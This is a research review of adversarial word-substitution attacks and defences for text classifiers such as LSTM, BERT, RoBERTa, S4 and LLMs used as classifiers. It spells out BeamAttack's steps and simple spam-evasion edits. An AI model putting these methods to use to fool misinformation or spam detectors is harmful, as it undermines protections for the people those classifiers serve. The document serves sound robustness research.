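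The filter on sentence similarity had less effect. Without it, BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB. Retraining BERT on examples that had fooled it raised its accuracy under attack on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the share of words the attack had to change rose from 16.7% to 21.0%.

These accuracies overstate BERT's errors, because many of TextFooler's substitutes change the review's meaning. Jin and colleagues' readers gave edited MR sentences the original label 92% of the time, but those sentences came from the attack on the LSTM. For BERT, the readers judged only sentence pairs, where agreement was 85%.

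In 2025, Bouri and Saoud reported a similar baseline for BERT on IMDB, with 92.1% accuracy on clean text and 10.3% under the TextFooler attack. The model is the standard 12-layer BERT from 2018, so the result confirms the earlier finding for that model but isn't evidence about newer ones.

In the same comparison, some defences kept far more of BERT's accuracy. Text-CRS, which averages predictions over randomly altered inputs, reached 84.4% accuracy under TextFooler, and Bouri and Saoud's growth-bound penalty reached 90.6%, 1.5 points below clean accuracy. They derive the penalty for convolutional, LSTM and state-space layers but not for self-attention, so it presumably acts on layers above BERT. If the result holds against other attacks, BERT's weakness lies largely in how the fine-tuned classifier uses the pretrained vectors.

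### Stronger searches and smaller differences

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced BODEGA, a framework for testing classifiers of online misinformation, which gives a cleaner comparison between an LSTM and BERT. The paper trains a bidirectional LSTM from scratch but uses BERT's tokeniser, so both models split text into the same tokens, although they still differ in architecture, size and pretraining. The attacker can see confidence scores and send unlimited queries.

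Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, used this framework to test BeamAttack, which searches more widely than TextFooler.

1. Rank the words, either by masking each one and recording the change in the logits or by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the text.
2. For the next word in the ranking, take likely replacements from RoBERTa. Keeping the word or deleting it is also an option.
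3. Score all the new versions with the target classifier and keep the few that do most to lower confidence in the original label.
4. Continue until several versions have flipped the label, then choose the one that an automatic measure of meaning rates closest to the original.

The attacks targeted the LSTM, BERT and a RoBERTa model already trained on adversarial examples. The models' five tasks were to recognise partisan news, propaganda, false claims, rumours and misinformation about Covid-19. The table gives the average success rate of BeamAttack and two older attacks over these tasks.

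| Attack | LSTM | BERT | Adversarially trained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 44% | 36% | 26% |
| BERT-Attack (word substitutions) | 85% | 72% | 57% |
| BeamAttack | 99% | 95% | 97% |

Under the two older attacks, the models rank in the expected order. The LSTM and BERT split words into the same pieces, so BERT's lead of 8 points under misspellings and 13 under word substitutions must come from something other than how words are split. Under BeamAttack, the order almost disappears.

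Fazla and colleagues describe their success rate as over 99%. That matches their LSTM results, but lower rates on rumour detection, 80% for BERT and 87% for RoBERTa, reduce the averages for those two models. They report 97.16% across all tasks and target models. They count any changed decision as a success, including a change from a wrong label to the right one, so their rates don't measure quite the same thing as TextFooler's.

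Because of RoBERTa's extra training, the attack had to change the meaning of texts more to fool it. In propaganda detection, BeamAttack succeeded 97% of the time against both the LSTM and RoBERTa, but the automatic score for preserved meaning, where 1 means no change, was 0.80 for the LSTM's texts and 0.55 for RoBERTa's. The success rate alone does not show this difference, because an attack with unlimited queries and loose rules can keep editing until the prediction changes.

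The automatic score averaged 0.84 for RoBERTa on fact-checking, but human judges were much harsher. In a sample of fact-checking texts, 96% of them aimed at RoBERTa, they judged that only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues attribute the changes in meaning to RoBERTa's suggested words, which fit the sentence but can include antonyms, and suspect that deletions produced much of the nonsense.

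In fact-checking, changing a name or number can make a false claim true, so a model that changes its label is often right. Film reviews are usually more redundant, so a small edit is less likely to change their sentiment. BeamAttack shows that a persistent search can almost always change the decisions of BERT and RoBERTa, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often those models make mistakes.

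### State-space models

Transformers compare every word with every other, which becomes expensive for long texts. State-space models return to a running state, as in a recurrent network, but update it by a simpler rule. In S4, an early model of this type, each layer computes

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B v_t and y_t = C h_t + D v_t,

where v_t is the word's vector, h_t the state and y_t the output. The matrices stay the same at every step. There are no gates, so no single word can make the layer erase its memory, as a word can in an LSTM.

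Within one layer, the effect of a word swap is easy to calculate. Replacing v with v′ changes the output k steps later by exactly

C A^k B (v′ − v),

and the effects of several swaps simply add up. The accumulation account of the sensitivity view therefore holds exactly inside the layer, though a full classifier also contains non-linear functions that can make swaps interact.

Bouri and Saoud tested S4 on IMDB in what they call the first study of its robustness in text classification. The model's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 88.1%, close to that of the CNN and LSTM, but word-substitution attacks reduced it severely. Training with the growth-bound penalty raised accuracy under attack to 49.4% for PWWS, 42.6% for particle swarm and 52.6% for TextFooler. With the same penalty, the LSTM reached 76.8% under PWWS and 84.3% under particle swarm.

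One possible reason is that the penalty fits S4 badly. As with the CNN, rescaling the weights (here, enlarging B and shrinking C) can lower the penalty without changing any prediction, so the drop in the total penalty from 7,375 to 4,219 doesn't prove that the model's response became flatter.

S4's poor result still shows that removing gates isn't enough to make a sequential model robust. But it can't show whether S4 is inherently weaker than an LSTM, because the comparison used only one training method and the results depend on how well that method suits each design.

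Mamba, a later and more widely used state-space model, lets the current word influence how the state changes, so it brings back something like a gate. Bouri and Saoud name it as future work. The group's next paper went in another direction. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, return to the LSTM and the CNN and add a penalty on curvature, the rate at which a network's slopes themselves change. Their bound on the output's movement is

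Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|,

where M_j limits the slope for input j, T_jk limits the curvature and δ_j is the change in input j.

The first sum is already a valid limit if M_j holds over the whole range of inputs, as their definition requires. Adding the second sum can only loosen the guarantee, so any benefit must come from how the penalty affects training. Their headline figure is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo! Answers, but the group's earlier networks labelled at most 75% of the unedited questions correctly. Accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy on the same texts, so the two papers are probably not measuring the same thing.

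### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can label a review without training on labelled examples. The user supplies an instruction and the review, the model generates an answer in words, and a program maps the answer to a label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) calls a model used this way a zero-shot classifier and attacks it by editing the text to be classified while leaving the instruction unchanged.

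Such a classifier would be a good test of the theory of accidental links because it isn't fitted to IMDB's labelled reviews. If it failed on the same swaps as an LSTM trained on those reviews, chance word counts in them couldn't explain its failures. Real differences in how people use near-synonyms would remain a possible cause, because pretraining text contains them too.

Most of the recent evidence comes from edits that were not designed to cause errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) adds typos at different rates and compares small, medium and large models from several families. Larger models generally score higher, but typos lower their performance too. The loss also depends on the task. A 10% typo rate had almost no effect on Qwen models when they judged whether one sentence follows from another, but it had a larger effect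 on mathematical word problems. Sentiment classification is probably closer to the first task, since a reader can often recover the opinion from the intact words.

*Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (2026) tests a transformer sentiment classifier on ordinary rewordings. Replacing words with synonyms hardly changed its labels, but typos changed noticeably more of them. The labels also stayed stable when the word order changed, which the paper attributes to the transformer's grasp of context. However, a bag-of-words model would keep every label the same in this test because it ignores word order.

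*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports the opposite result for synonyms and typos in a different task, using a language model to mark students' answers. Synonym substitution reduced the model's reliability more than typos, scanning errors or added words did, and paraphrasing did little harm. In two wrongly rejected answers discussed in the paper, the model penalised synonyms that had changed the meaning or damaged the grammar. A student's answer may depend on one exact technical term, so a near-synonym can make it wrong. Some of the apparent weakness is therefore a reasonable response to a worse answer, as with BERT and "baffling".

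Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise spam text messages. They then replaced letters with digits, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", added stray spaces and appended a polite closing phrase. The model still classified all of the few messages they tried as spam. Because these edits were fixed, the result is little evidence that DistilBERT would withstand a determined attacker who searches for edits that work. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, BERT did well on random rewordings but badly on those found by a search.

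Searching for edits that change a prediction is harder with a large language model than with BERT. TextFooler ranks words by small changes in the model's confidence, which an attacker can't see if the model answers only "positive" or "negative". The attacker could submit each version many times and count the answers, if they vary, or could prepare the edits on another model and hope they also work on the target. Cost is another obstacle, because at the 1,134 queries per review that BERT required, a test on 1,000 IMDB reviews would take more than a million calls.

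The definition of "success rate" also needs checking in results for language models. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies TextFooler to transformer language models and divides the number of flipped labels by the total number of test texts, including those the model already got wrong. Its "success rate" is therefore the robustness gap, which will be lower than a rate from Jin and colleagues even if the models are equally weak.

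*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* uses its BODEGA benchmark to run the same attacks on an LSTM, BERT (110 million parameters) and fine-tuned versions of two generative language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B (about two and seven billion). This allows a direct test of whether larger models are more robust, although the tasks concern misinformation and the Gemma models are small compared with the leading systems of 2026. An equivalent test for sentiment would use the same search method, list of checked synonyms and query limit to attack an LSTM and a current model, the latter both before and after fine-tuning.
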